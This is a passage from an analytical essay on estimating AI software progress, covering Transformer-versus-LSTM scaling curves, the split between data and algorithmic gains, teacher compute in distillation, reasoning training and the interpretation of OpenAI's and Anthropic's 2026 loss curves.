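As in the Rosetta Stone study, a forecaster has to pair each growth rate with its own scaling curve. If compute grows 4.2x a year and everyone uses the Retro Transformer, its curve predicts that the loss above the floor will fall 12 percent a year, because 4.2^(−0.089) is 0.88. Relative to an LSTM, effective compute grows 4.2 × 1.6, or 6.7x a year, but the LSTM's curve is flatter. 6.7^(−0.067) is also 0.88, so the predicted fall is the same. Applying the Transformer's exponent to the 6.7x rate would predict a fall of almost 16 percent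 a year, because it would count the Transformer's steeper curve twice.

The distinction matters most if training runs stop growing. Using an earlier version's figures, Forethought calculates that software efficiency rose 21,400x between 2017 and 2025 at the frontier, but would have risen only 155x for training runs fixed at 10¹⁸ FLOP. Most of that 155x comes from the change from LSTMs to Transformers. A legal limit on the size of training runs might therefore stay effective for longer than a 3x yearly efficiency gain suggests. It would also be harder for AI systems to speed up their own development without larger training runs. Both conclusions assume that future innovations will resemble past ones, but a new design could work very well at a fixed scale.

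### How far to trust the extrapolation

The 3,360x figure applies at about 10²² FLOP, but the experiments end near 10¹⁷, so it depends on the curves holding for another five orders of magnitude. The statistical errors on the exponents are tiny, at most 0.001, but they don't cover the possibility that the curves bend or that better settings would change them.

Gundlach and colleagues tested the effect of making the difference between the Transformer and LSTM exponents 25 percent smaller or larger. If the losses at 10¹⁶ FLOP stay as measured, the total ranges from 485x to 35,860x. That range includes Ho and colleagues' 22,000x, but its low end is about 45 times smaller than their estimate. If the other constants stay fixed instead, and the curves no longer have to match the measurements at 10¹⁶ FLOP, the total ranges from 17x to 2,160,000x. Scale-dependent changes account for most of the total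 in all of these cases, so that conclusion is much more robust than the total itself.

The LSTM may also have been poorly tuned. Gundlach and colleagues searched for a good learning rate at eleven sizes and checked that a second layer made the LSTM worse, but they started from settings published in 2017 for small datasets. Those settings included dropout (randomly disabling parts of the network during training), and they found that turning it off lowered a small LSTM's loss from 6.5 to 5.9. If the fitted LSTM curve holds at that size, this change was equivalent to using about 8x as much compute, which is as large as the whole gap between the LSTM and the Modern Transformer in the small experiments. Another such discovery could change the total substantially, especially if it mattered more in larger models.

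Two other choices may have put the LSTM at a disadvantage. Its training passed corrections back through only 32 tokens at a time, while the Transformer could use all 128 tokens in each sequence. It also had a single layer at every size, and since nobody would build a one-layer LSTM with 10²⁵ FLOP, it is hard to know how well one would work. But 128 tokens is a very short window, and Transformers are thought to be especially good at using long texts, so a longer window might have widened the gap.

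*Rethinking LLM Advancement* makes a rough check at a larger scale, using published compute figures for translation systems from 2017. One Transformer trained with 3.3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP did at least as well as a rival that used 23 times as much, and a larger one trained with 2.3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP roughly matched a rival that used 52 times as much. The fitted curves predict gains over an LSTM of about 90x and 175x with those amounts of compute. The observed gains are three or four times smaller, but the second rival was a group of convolutional networks, not an LSTM. The check supports a large gain that increases with scale, and gives some reason to think the extrapolation is too high.

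A later recurrent design, xLSTM, makes it harder to say what the Transformer itself contributed. Like an LSTM, it carries a memory from token to token. *xLSTM Scaling Laws* (2025) finds that xLSTMs and Transformers of the same size perform about equally well when each is the best size for its compute budget. For a given budget, the best xLSTM is larger than the best Transformer, which suggests that xLSTMs use compute at least as efficiently. The growing gap in Gundlach and colleagues' experiments may therefore reflect the weaknesses of the old LSTM rather than a limit on all recurrent networks. If researchers had kept improving LSTMs after 2017, the alternative to the Transformer might have been much better than the LSTM in those experiments.

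The list of innovations is incomplete too. It omits better tokenizers, for which the paper cites a possible saving of up to 1.68x. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* doubts that figure because it seems to come from using an English-only tokenizer on text in many languages. It also guesses that improvements to the core learning algorithm since 2018, apart from the Transformer, add up to less than 10x. *I believe open data pretty strongly contradicts your claims* objects that recent open models use many methods the experiments didn't test, including the optimizer Muon, which it credits with about 2x by itself. Muon came after 2023, so it can't explain a gap in the earlier period, but it suggests that there are still useful changes to find without a new architecture.

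The experiments also leave out post-training. Every model was trained on the same web text, so the 3,360x excludes gains from better data, which Patel and Han tested separately in *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (2026).

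## Separating better data from better algorithms

Some researchers think that better data has contributed more to software progress than better algorithms have.

### Millidge's argument

In an August 2025 essay, *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, the AI researcher Beren Millidge argues that much of what forecasters call algorithmic progress is really better data. Millidge would model compute, algorithms and data as three separate terms.

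The essay's main evidence is that training data has changed a great deal while architectures have stayed similar. Developers once trained on web pages with little curation. They now filter the pages heavily and add synthetic data (text written by other models), much of it aimed at the tasks they want the model to do. Alibaba's Qwen3 has almost the same architecture as Meta's older Llama 2 but performs far better. Microsoft's small Phi models also improved substantially with size and compute held fixed.

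Developers also buy data for reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and learns from its scores. The data includes close copies of websites such as Airbnb and Amazon for the model to practise on, and recordings of people using them. Scale AI and Surge AI, which supply labelled data, each had revenue of around $1 billion, which Millidge thinks came mostly from large AI laboratories. Epoch AI says that OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions on data, including these practice environments.

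Laboratories' spending on data shows how much they value it, but not how much compute it saves. Comparing Qwen3 with Llama 2 doesn't isolate the effect of better data either, because Qwen3's training set was also bigger, and the extra tokens count as compute. People may also credit scale with an improvement that came from data, because no laboratory has released a model of GPT-4's size trained on GPT-3's data. Millidge expects that such a model would be much worse than GPT-4.

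Some of the improvement may also be narrow. Millidge compares it to the Flynn effect, the long rise in human IQ scores, because the new data closely matches what benchmarks measure. Llama 2 would probably beat Qwen3 at recalling obscure forum posts from 2008, but benchmarks don't test that.

Millidge calls the evidence "just vibes" and proposes a better test. It would train models using methods from 2022 and 2025, each on data from both years and with the same compute, to see how much of the gain comes from the methods and how much from the data.

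### Crossing old and new recipes with old and new data

In September 2026 Patel and Han published an experiment much like this. For each year from 2019 to 2025 they chose one public model recipe (an architecture, optimizer and training settings) and one public corpus (a collection of training text). The recipes run from GPT-2 to OLMo-2, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. The oldest corpus, OpenWebText, has about 9 billion tokens from web pages linked in upvoted Reddit posts. The newest, UltraFineWeb, is far larger, and its developers filtered it with a classifier, a small model that predicts which pages will be useful for training.

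Patel and Han trained models with five compute budgets, from 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁹ FLOP. At each budget they tried several model sizes and used the one with the lowest loss on held-out text from the corpus it was trained on. All models had the same tokenizer and 2,048-token context window. They scored the models on OLMES, an average of ten fairly easy benchmarks, mostly multiple-choice, and calculated the compute-equivalent gain of each newer recipe and corpus.

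Researchers can't use loss to compare corpora. If they test each model on text from its own corpus, a corpus full of repetitive boilerplate will look good because it is easy to predict. If they test every model on the same text, the corpus most similar to that text has an advantage. For example, adding Wikipedia to a GPT-3 training set lowered perplexity on a Wikipedia test.

Loss is better for comparing architectures than for comparing datasets. *LLMs on the Line* (2025) found that changing the pretraining data substantially shifted the relationship between a model's loss on one text and its loss on another, while changing the architecture barely affected it. Models with different architectures but the same training data will therefore tend to have similar losses on other texts if their losses on one text are equal, but models trained on different data may not.

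For the same reason, an analyst shouldn't multiply Patel and Han's data gain by the 3,360x gain from the retraining experiments, which is based on loss. The 6.5x gap between that figure and Ho and colleagues' 22,000x doesn't measure data's contribution either, because both figures are based on loss.

At 10¹⁹ FLOP, Patel and Han found a 12.0x gain from data and a 3.7x gain from model recipes. Taking the sixth root of each gives its yearly rate over the six years:

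| Change, 2019 to 2025 | Total gain | Gain per year (one standard deviation either way) |
|---|---|---|
| Better data | 12.0x | 1.51x (1.45x–1.57x) |
| Better model recipes | 3.7x | 1.24x (1.19x–1.29x) |
| Both, measured together | about 15x | 1.57x (1.49x–1.65x) |

The data gain is 3.24 times the model gain as a raw multiple but only 1.9 times as large on a log scale, where data accounts for 66 percent of the combined gain. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* makes a similar guess for nanochat, attributing 8x to data and 5x to learning algorithms.

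The last row of the table complicates this split because the two gains are not independent. If they were, together they would save 44x, or 1.88x a year. The measured saving is 15x, only slightly more than data saves alone. Assuming each single gain describes a change from the 2019 starting point, data contributes more than algorithms in either order, but its share of the logarithm of 15x is 92 percent counting data first and 52 percent counting it last. The Shapley value, which averages the two orders, is 72 percent.

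Patel and Han nevertheless describe the gains as mostly independent. They scored all 49 combinations of recipe and corpus at 3.16 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, and found that giving each recipe and each corpus a fixed number of points explained 88 percent of the variance in scores. The other 12 percent includes interactions and noise, which can't be separated because they trained each combination only once.

Both results can be true, because one is measured in benchmark points and the other in compute. If scores rise faster with compute on the new corpus, a recipe that adds the same number of points on both corpora will save less compute on the new one.

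The combined rate of 1.57x a year is also well below the usual 3x. Patel and Han suggest that some innovations help only in larger runs or with longer texts, and they didn't test better tokenizers, synthetic data or data from paid experts. The choice of test matters too. The Pile, a corpus that includes scientific papers, computer code and legal opinions, did worse than the older OpenWebText on OLMES. Papers, code and legal opinions may do little to help a model answer everyday questions in English, and a programming test might well have reversed the result.

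### What small models can't show

The largest budget in this experiment, 10¹⁹ FLOP, is about one thirty-thousandth of GPT-3's training compute. Patel and Han warn that filtering helps small models more than large ones. A small model can store little, so junk displaces useful material, while a large model has capacity to spare.

Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) found evidence for this in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*. They took a random sample of 670 million tokens from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and made five filtered versions, the strictest of which kept 2.1 percent of the text. They then trained models of different sizes for as long as training seemed to help, often repeating the text many times. Models with 15 million parameters trained on the unfiltered text seemed unlikely ever to catch up with those trained on most of the filtered versions, but with 330 million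 parameters or more, the models trained on unfiltered text eventually beat those trained on any of the five. Larger models even benefited from extra pages whose words the researchers had shuffled.

This doesn't mean that laboratories should stop filtering now, because Mohri and colleagues project that the full 240-trillion-token archive could become better than a standard filtered version only at about 10³⁰ FLOP, roughly a thousand times the estimated training compute of GPT-6 Astra. Very strict filters can become harmful at much lower compute. In *Introspective X Training* (2026), models trained only on the highest-quality tier of a corpus started to do worse beyond about 10²¹ FLOP, apparently because they had used up the good text and were overfitting to it.

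Large runs also need large corpora, and the experiment hardly measures the benefit of a larger corpus. By the common rule of 20 tokens per parameter, a budget of 10¹⁹ FLOP calls for about 6 billion tokens, fewer than OpenWebText contains. A budget of 10²³ FLOP calls for about 580 billion, so a developer with only OpenWebText would have to train on it 64 times. In large runs, corpus size may therefore matter more and filtering less.

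Patel and Han also think 3.7x understates the value of model research, because its main contribution was to make larger training runs possible. *Architecture Research as Addressing Constraints to Scaling* (Millidge, 2026) gives examples. QK norm, which keeps some of the numbers inside a Transformer from growing too large, barely changes the loss of a small model but is vital for keeping a large training run stable. Mixture of experts has allowed developers to scale models from hundreds of billions of parameters to about 10 trillion.

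A compute-equivalent gain can't measure this kind of benefit. If training with the old recipe fails at 10²⁵ FLOP, adding compute won't help it match the new recipe, so the gain has no finite value. The 12.0x and 3.7x are therefore estimates for very small models, and applying either to frontier models would require further evidence.

### Comparing web corpora at larger scale

*DataComp-LM* (2024) tests corpora in larger models. It fixes the training code and lets researchers change only the data, so differences in score come from the corpus. With a 7-billion-parameter model, four existing corpora scored between 34.2 and 36.9 on CORE, a combined score from 22 tests. According to Gundlach and colleagues, most historical web corpora in the study are within about 3x of one another in compute efficiency, at budgets from 10²⁰ to 10²² FLOP.

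The 3x is much smaller than Patel and Han's 12.0x, but it excludes the study's own corpus, DCLM-Baseline, whose developers claim a 10x gain. They used a classifier to keep the best tenth of pages that had already passed simpler filters. In a matched test, this filter raised the CORE score to 41.0, well above the scores for all four existing corpora. The two studies are compatible if much of the progress came from recent classifier-based filtering. Progress would then have been slower than the average of 1.51x a year at first and faster later.

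A newer corpus has improved on DCLM-Baseline. In *FLUX* (2026), a 3-billion-parameter model trained on the newer corpus matched DCLM-Baseline's score with 34.4 percent less compute, an efficiency gain of about 1.5x in less than two years.

*DataComp-LM* also supports Millidge's claim at a larger scale. Its main model has 7 billion parameters and a fairly ordinary Transformer design, and was trained on 2.6 trillion tokens. By the usual rule of thumb, it used 1.3 times as much compute as the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, but scored 63.7 percent on MMLU, compared with 45.8 percent for Llama 2. Some of the difference may come from training methods, because the model's developers averaged two versions of it near the end of training.

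The filter's developers trained its classifier to recognise text that resembles instructions with answers, or popular Reddit explanations of difficult subjects. It beat a similar classifier trained on Wikipedia by 5.3 points on CORE. The gain may be smaller in other uses, because many of the tests consist of questions and the filter favours text that looks like good answers. Leaked questions are an unlikely explanation for the gain, since removing text that overlapped with MMLU and another test didn't lower the scores.

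The ranking of corpora hardly depends on the training method. DCLM-Baseline beat two older corpora under all five combinations of learning rate and weight decay (a setting that keeps parameters small), and rankings were similar for Mamba, a design very different from the Transformer. But the size of the gain can depend heavily on the method:

| MMLU score | Without the new filter | With the new filter |
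|---|---|---|
| Low learning rate | 25.4 | 29.2 |
| High learning rate | 25.5 | 38.3 |

The filter alone adds 3.8 points and the higher learning rate alone adds 0.1, but together they add 12.9. Guessing scores 25 percent on this test, so part of the effect may be that a model has to reach a certain level before its score changes at all. On CORE, where this is less of a problem, the interaction is smaller, and 1.7 of the 5.8 points appear only when the two changes are combined.

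### Counting the teacher's compute

Filtering web pages usually takes little compute compared with training. Synthetic data and distillation, however, depend on a teacher model, which may have taken far more compute to train than the student model that learns from it.

DistilBERT is an early example, made in 2019 by distilling Google's language model BERT. According to Epoch AI, it kept 97 percent of BERT's capability with 40 percent fewer parameters and 3 percent of the training compute. An analyst who counts only DistilBERT's own training compute will record an efficiency gain of about 33x.

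If BERT's training compute is 1, training both BERT and the student takes 1.03. Distillation saves compute when the teacher has other uses, such as training more students. With ten such students, each one's share of the total is 0.13, a gain of 7.7x over training BERT. With a hundred, it is 0.04, a gain of 25x.

Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Scaling Laws*, reached a similar conclusion from experiments with students and teachers of up to 12.6 billion parameters. Distillation beats ordinary training if the teacher already exists or will serve many students, but only up to a compute level that rises with the student's size. If a developer would have to train a teacher for just one student, ordinary training is the better use of the compute. A better teacher can produce a worse student if the student can't learn to imitate it.

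Running the teacher also takes compute, although a model uses only about a third as many operations per parameter to process a token as to train on it. If the teacher has ten times as many parameters as the student, it uses about 20 operations on each token for every 6 that the student uses in training. Leaving out the teacher's operations can understate the compute by a factor of more than four, even without counting the compute used to train the teacher.

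In an invented example, an old method needs 10²⁴ FLOP to reach a given score. A small new model trained on a teacher's synthetic text reaches it with 2 × 10²² FLOP. Better algorithms provide a 2x gain, and the analyst attributes the remaining 25x to data. That 25x leaves out the 1.8 × 10²³ FLOP used to train the teacher and generate the text.

| Compute the analyst counts | Total gain | Gain from data | Data's share of the logarithm |
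|---|---|---|---|
| Student only | 50x | 25x | 82% |
| Student and a tenth of the teacher's compute | 26x | 13x | 79% |
| Student and all of the teacher's compute | 5x | 2.5x | 57% |

The right row depends on the question. A company that can already use a teacher's outputs only has to pay for the student and the text, so the first row is a reasonable guide to how cheaply it can catch up. A forecaster estimating what the next frontier model will require should count all of the teacher's training, unless the developer would have trained the teacher anyway.

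Some of Millidge's evidence is open to this objection. Microsoft trained the Phi models partly on textbooks written by OpenAI's GPT models, so their efficiency at a fixed amount of compute comes partly from compute that OpenAI had already used. Ho and colleagues warn that distillation and large amounts of synthetic data could affect their own estimates in the same way. These practices probably don't fully explain fast software progress, since some studies that tried to exclude such models still found very high rates, according to Epoch AI. But even frontier models can be hard to classify. Epoch AI thinks there is some chance that OpenAI partly distilled o3 from GPT-4.5.

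### What a three-way split has to hold fixed

A split into compute, algorithms and data adds a term to the accounting identity, and a further term for interactions:

ln E = ln C + ln A + ln D + I

E is effective compute and C is training compute. A is the gain from new algorithms with the old data, D is the gain from new data with the old algorithms, and I is the gain from changing both, minus A and D. If A and D are the gains Patel and Han found from changing the algorithms or the data alone, their results give I = ln(15/44), or about −1.1. That is nearly as large in magnitude as the 1.3 gain from better model recipes. An analyst who leaves out I has to include its effect in one of the other terms.

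To estimate the terms, researchers need to train a model with each of the four combinations of old or new algorithms and old or new data, using the same total compute each time. That total should include the compute used to filter and generate the data, and a stated share of the compute used to train any teacher model. They also need to evaluate every model on the same tests, chosen before anyone selects the data. Several kinds of test would help show whether a better corpus improves the model broadly or mainly on questions like those its filter selects for.

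The best training settings depend on the data. Kim, Kotha and colleagues found in *Pre-training under Infinite Compute* that when compute is plentiful but text is limited, the best weight decay is 30 times the usual value. Researchers should therefore give each combination of data and algorithm the same amount of tuning, not the same settings, and let the model size and the number of passes through the data vary.

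Researchers also have to decide whether to count some changes as data or as algorithms. A classifier that selects web pages is an algorithm, but it improves the model by improving the data. A new tokenizer changes both the model and the number of tokens in a given text. Either choice is defensible as long as researchers make it before they calculate the shares and don't count the same gain twice.

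Finally, they would need to repeat the comparison over a wide range of compute. Strict data filters can stop helping in large runs, and some model improvements help only there, so A, D and I may all change with C. Testing the four combinations at 10¹⁹ FLOP gives the split only at that scale, but a forecaster needs to know how it changes as training runs grow.

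## Explaining gains since 2024: reasoning training and laboratories' own figures

Patel and Han's experiment, like most of the regressions and retraining studies, covers only pretraining. Since 2024, developers have put much of their effort into post-training. They make reasoning models using reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks the model's answers and training makes the steps that led to correct answers more likely.

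Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, says that, roughly, pretraining gives a model knowledge, post-training lets it use that knowledge, and the software around the model lets it apply the knowledge to a task. Pretraining loss, the usual measure of progress, covers only the first of these. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, points out that this loss does not depend on reinforcement learning. An attribution based on loss therefore gives reasoning training no credit, however much it improves the model.

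### How much post-training can add

Davidson and colleagues catalogued post-training gains in 2023, before reasoning models existed. Most of the techniques they studied improved benchmark scores by more than a fivefold increase in training compute would have, and some by more than a 20-fold increase. Fine-tuning typically cost less than 1 percent as much as the original training. Ho and Berg (2025) estimated that the gain from early reasoning models was equivalent to a roughly 10-fold increase in training compute.

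If pretraining efficiency grows 2.8x a year, it grows 7.8x in two years. A 10x gain from reasoning training in the same two years raises the total to 78x, or 8.9x a year. That is close to Anson Ho's best guess of 10x a year, which allows for post-training. But if the gain from reasoning training happens only once, the rate falls back to 2.8x a year after those two years.

OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 show that such a gain can come with almost no change in pretraining loss. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the two models had about the same pretraining loss, but GPT-4o scored 127 and o3 scored 149 on Epoch AI's capability scale, the ECI. OpenAI released o3 eleven months after GPT-4o. At a recent frontier trend of 16.6 points a year, the best score would rise by about 15 points in that time, compared with the 22 points between these two models. Lorica attributes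 much of the gain to reinforcement learning. Some of it also comes from o3 using more computation on each answer.

### When more compute looks like better software

Post-training can also mislead an analyst who uses benchmark scores instead of loss. Suppose a developer uses 100 units of compute for pretraining and 1 for reinforcement learning. Increasing the reinforcement learning compute tenfold raises the total from 101 to 110, or 9 percent. If the model then improves as much as it would have from doubling all training compute, an analyst who compares scores with total compute will record a software gain of about 1.8x, although the developer may have invented nothing and only done more reinforcement learning.

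This can't go on for long. Once reinforcement learning takes 100 units, another tenfold increase raises the total from 200 to 1,100.

Epoch AI says GPT-5 had a smaller training budget because OpenAI chose to scale up post-training, which was still a small portion of training compute, and doing so on a model as large as GPT-4.5 would have taken too much time or too much compute for experiments.

Reinforcement learning also changes how developers pretrain. The model has to generate a lot of text during this training, so a smaller model saves compute at that stage, even if it takes more compute to pretrain. Patel and Han note that frontier models are up to 100x overtrained by the Chinchilla standard, which means developers train them on far more text than it recommends for their size. These models have a higher loss than a larger model trained with the same compute, so a curve of loss against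 training compute would make developers' methods look worse than they are.

### The speed-up of 2024

Epoch AI finds that the best ECI score began to rise 90 percent faster in April 2024. METR's time horizon, which is how long a person takes to do the longest tasks AI can complete, began to grow 40 percent faster that October. Epoch AI notes that this roughly coincides with the rise of reasoning models.

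The dates match only loosely, because OpenAI didn't release its first reasoning model, o1-preview, until September. Either the April estimate is a few months early or something else contributed. Epoch AI also warns that several things changed over the same few months. Developers used more reinforcement learning and more computation per answer, and models began to produce reasoning tokens. A break in the trend can't show which of these changes mattered most.

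Epoch AI found an exception when it built another index from WeirdML V2, a test in which a model gets five attempts to submit working code and has no outside tools. A single straight line fitted those results best, with no acceleration. Epoch AI suggests that reinforcement learning hasn't focused on such constrained tasks. If that is right, the 2024 speed-up came partly from what developers trained for, and an index made of benchmarks they heavily targeted overstates how general the speed-up was.

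### OpenAI publishes its losses

Until recently, outsiders had almost no loss figures for leading models. On 22 November 2026, OpenAI published the losses of 13 base models (models that have only had pretraining), going back to GPT-3.5. It measured them all on the same held-out text from its own codebase. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) argues that training better predictors of data drives AI progress, and that most other techniques harness the intelligence this produces.

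A summary in *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026) gives some of the figures. The last column converts each loss into the geometric mean of the probabilities the model gave to the right tokens.

| Model | Loss | Probability of the right token |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40% |
| A later model that began producing major results in mathematics | 0.76 | 47% |
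| Range in which OpenAI expects further transformative capabilities | 0.68–0.70 | About 50% |

In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, METR's analysis of these data, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two joined straight lines to loss against release date. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, which is 7.1 times as fast. Other ways of fitting the trend give a speed-up of 4 to 10 times, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

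The ratio is so large mainly because the first slope is so small. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, observes that GPT-5.2's pretraining was hardly better than that of GPT-4, a model almost three years older, and concludes that OpenAI's progress between 2023 and late 2025 came almost entirely from post-training and reasoning. The exception was GPT-4.5, a much larger model with about the same loss as the later GPT-5.5. Some of the fall in 2026 therefore only brought OpenAI's main line of models down to the loss GPT-4.5 had already reached. Tracking the lowest loss so far, instead of fitting all the models, would show a steeper early trend and a smaller acceleration.

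Nobody outside OpenAI can convert the fall into a compute-equivalent gain, because the conversion depends on the floor of the scaling law. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) lists the unknown floor among four difficulties that Pachocki's post acknowledges.

The estimate of software progress depends heavily on the assumed floor. Assuming a scaling exponent of 0.05, going from GPT-4's 0.91 to the later model's 0.76 without better methods would take 37 times as much compute if the floor is zero, and about 1,060 times as much if it is 0.4. If the later model used 50 times GPT-4's compute, a floor of zero would imply no software progress, while a floor of 0.4 would imply a 21-fold gain.

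### Why loss might have fallen faster

The simplest explanation is that OpenAI used more compute. Raschka would like to see the same chart with training FLOP on the horizontal axis, and that is the most useful missing information for attributing the gains. Another possible explanation is faster research, possibly because AI systems now do some of it. Either would produce a bend in a chart plotted against release date.

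On the LessWrong forum, gw (2026) argues for a less exciting explanation in *gw's Shortform*, that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then released the accumulated progress at once. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, described a model from around March 2026, code-named Spud, as two years of research coming to fruition together. The model's date is close to the February break in METR's fit.

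gw then estimates five or six months between Spud and GPT-6.2 Astra. Outside estimates put the largest training runs at three or four months, so there was time to fix the pretraining problems, apply the research that had piled up and scale up again with computers OpenAI already had. gw doesn't claim to know that this happened, but considers it the null hypothesis and thinks METR made a mistake by leaving it out.

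A backlog of unused research can make progress appear to speed up more than readers might expect, even when the pace of research is steady. Suppose a laboratory's research would lower loss by 0.06 every year, but for three years its released models improve by only 0.02 a year. That leaves a backlog of 0.12. If the laboratory uses all of it in the fourth year, along with that year's 0.06, loss falls by 0.18, nine times as much as the year before. In the fifth year the rate returns to 0.06.

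Larsen and colleagues expect the same if laboratories agree to a limit on loss without limiting algorithmic research. Unused methods would accumulate, and a company that broke the limit could catch up very quickly.

GPT-4.5 doesn't fully fit gw's account, because OpenAI did train one much larger model during the two years. It supports a milder version, in which OpenAI could lower the loss but couldn't turn such a large model into a practical product. If so, some of the later models' improvement would have come from research and some from finally being able to use a big pretraining run.

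Measurement could also produce part of the bend. Mowshowitz reports a concern that OpenAI's figures don't correct for the new tokenizer introduced with GPT-4o. If a tokenizer splits the same code into 5 percent fewer tokens, each token carries more information and is harder to predict. A loss of 0.91 per new token would then equal 0.86 per old token. Without a correction, the figures would understate progress between GPT-4 and GPT-4o and make the early trend too flat. This wouldn't explain the steep fall in 2026 unless OpenAI changed the tokenizer again.

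Toby Ord, a philosopher who writes about AI scaling, has suggested that the shape of the chart is an artifact. He also objects that newer models train on more code, which makes them better at predicting OpenAI's code in particular. Mowshowitz doubts that the shape is an artifact but notes that OpenAI itself admits there isn't much held-out data.

In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov used open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, to test whether the choice of text matters. Losses on web text, code and a miscellaneous mix were strongly correlated, and all the texts were newer than the models' training data. This makes Ord's objection about code less worrying, though OpenAI may have shifted toward code more than these models' developers did.

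Each explanation predicts something that OpenAI could check:

| Explanation | What else should be true |
|---|---|
| More training compute | Loss plotted against compute stays on the old curve |
| Faster research | Small models trained with each new method, at fixed compute, show gains arriving faster by date of discovery |
| Release of stored-up progress | Many of the methods date from 2024 and 2025, and the fall slows once OpenAI has used them |
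| A change in measurement | The bend shrinks when loss is calculated per character or on other texts |

These can all be partly true. Based on public information, a backlog and a larger training run explain the timing without any change in the pace of research, so the sevenfold figure alone is weak evidence that AI has sped up pretraining research.

### The benchmarks did not bend

If loss tracks capability, a sevenfold acceleration should show up in benchmark scores, but METR sees no matching break in either the ECI or its own METR Capability Index. Techkoll reports that in a research note of 5 December, METR researchers Kinniment, Shetty and Goodrich suggest this is because models also differ in how well they use a large number of output tokens, and getting better at this can raise scores even when loss barely changes. Both indexes let models use output tokens flexibly.

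On this account, OpenAI's gains came mainly from better use of output tokens until late 2025, and lower pretraining loss has contributed more since then. As a hypothetical example, suppose an index gains 13 points from reasoning and 2 from pretraining in one year, then 5 from reasoning and 10 from pretraining in the next. The index rises by 15 points in both years, even though loss falls five times as fast in the second.

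The explanation works only if one kind of progress slows down just as the other speeds up. That could happen, since a laboratory has a limited number of researchers and chips and can move them from one to the other. But METR presents it as a hypothesis in a note that has had less review than its usual research, and the published data don't test it.

Ivanov's study gives a rough idea of how large the part outside pretraining can be. It covers 19 open-weight reasoning models, from 8 billion to 1 trillion parameters, released between January 2025 and July 2026. Ivanov fitted this formula:

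ECI score = constant + a × loss of the base model + b × release date

The loss is normalised so that different tokenizers don't affect it. The formula explains 90 percent of the variation, and b, the gain at a fixed loss, is 6.9 points a year (95 percent interval 4.8 to 9.0). The open-weight frontier rose 13.3 points a year, so progress at a fixed loss was about 52 percent as fast as progress overall (interval 35 to 75 percent).

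This rate is far below the 22 points that separate GPT-4o and o3. Every model in Ivanov's sample already has reasoning training, so b measures how quickly post-training improves after a developer has adopted reasoning training. GPT-4o came before reasoning training was introduced and o3 came after, so a forecaster who extrapolated from that pair would be assuming that the gain from introducing it recurs every year.

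The 52 percent estimate calls for caution. Developers chose how much to spend on each part of training, so the selection bias that Whitfill describes applies here too. The effect attributed to release date also includes any other improvement that doesn't lower the base model's loss, including training aimed at benchmarks. Analyzing one laboratory at a time can change the estimate considerably, though within the error bars. Ivanov doesn't know whether the result applies to closed models.

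### Anthropic's loss curve

Anthropic published its own loss curve on 4 December. According to Techkoll, METR says Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but less clearly than OpenAI's. This may be partly because OpenAI's loss had been rather flat, while Anthropic's had kept falling. The two companies used different texts, so their loss levels aren't comparable.

This fits gw's account fairly well. If something had sped up pretraining research across the industry, the two curves should bend similarly, whereas a backlog at OpenAI should cause a sharp bend only there. The weaker bend at Anthropic still needs an explanation, which could be larger models or faster research.

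Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, considers loss an excellent research tool that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. But large-scale reinforcement learning made Anthropic's models much more capable, as measured partly by the ECI, while leaving their loss almost unchanged. He concludes that loss misses much of what makes models capable. OpenAI also acknowledges that chain-of-thought reasoning doesn't lower a model's perplexity, so Pachocki and Kaplan disagree less about the facts than they seem to.

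### The trend break at Anthropic

METR's October 2026 assessment of Anthropic found a break in the growth of capability itself. METR estimates that Anthropic's internal capability index now rises roughly 29 points a year, about twice as fast as before. Anthropic's staff adapted the index from Epoch AI's code for the ECI. It uses about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them Anthropic's own, so its scores aren't comparable with the public ones. Some forecasters rely on this break. METR attributes most of the acceleration in Anthropic's research to AI assistance, but Tadepalli disputes that conclusion.

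nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a running page of comments, offered a different explanation in November 2026. The ECI frontier roughly doubled its speed in 2024, but separating the laboratories shows that this was an acceleration at OpenAI, whose models then dominated the frontier. Anthropic's models didn't speed up that year. They did so in late 2025, again by a factor of about two, and the break is visible in the public ECI without any internal data.

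Each of the two laboratories has doubled its pace once, at different times. If reasoning training had doubled the pace in 2024 and AI-assisted research had doubled it again in 2025, some laboratory should now be improving at four times the original rate, and none is. Nobody credited the 2024 doubling to coding agents, which weren't good enough then, so nostalgebraist asks why the 2025 one shouldn't also be due to large-scale reinforcement learning, which Anthropic took up later.

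This is a good argument, and the timing supports it. Researchers need months to adopt a new tool, use it to find better methods and train a model with them, so a break in late 2025 would have to come from the coding agents available several months earlier.

However, the argument depends on when Anthropic started using reinforcement learning on a large scale, because it released a model with a reasoning mode in February 2025, well before the break. Outsiders don't have the compute figures needed to date that start. The data on each laboratory are also sparse and noisy, as nostalgebraist says. And reinforcement learning can't explain any bend in Anthropic's pretraining loss.

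METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. This doesn't settle the dispute, because total compute can stay on its old trend while a company moves a larger share of it from pretraining to reinforcement learning, and early on even a small shift can matter a lot. A breakdown of each model's compute by training stage would be much better evidence than the total.

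The causes may also overlap. If AI systems write the practice tasks for reinforcement learning, AI assistance and reinforcement learning both contribute to the same gain, and any percentage split between them depends on a convention for dividing shared credit, such as the Shapley value.

### A steeper line or a jump

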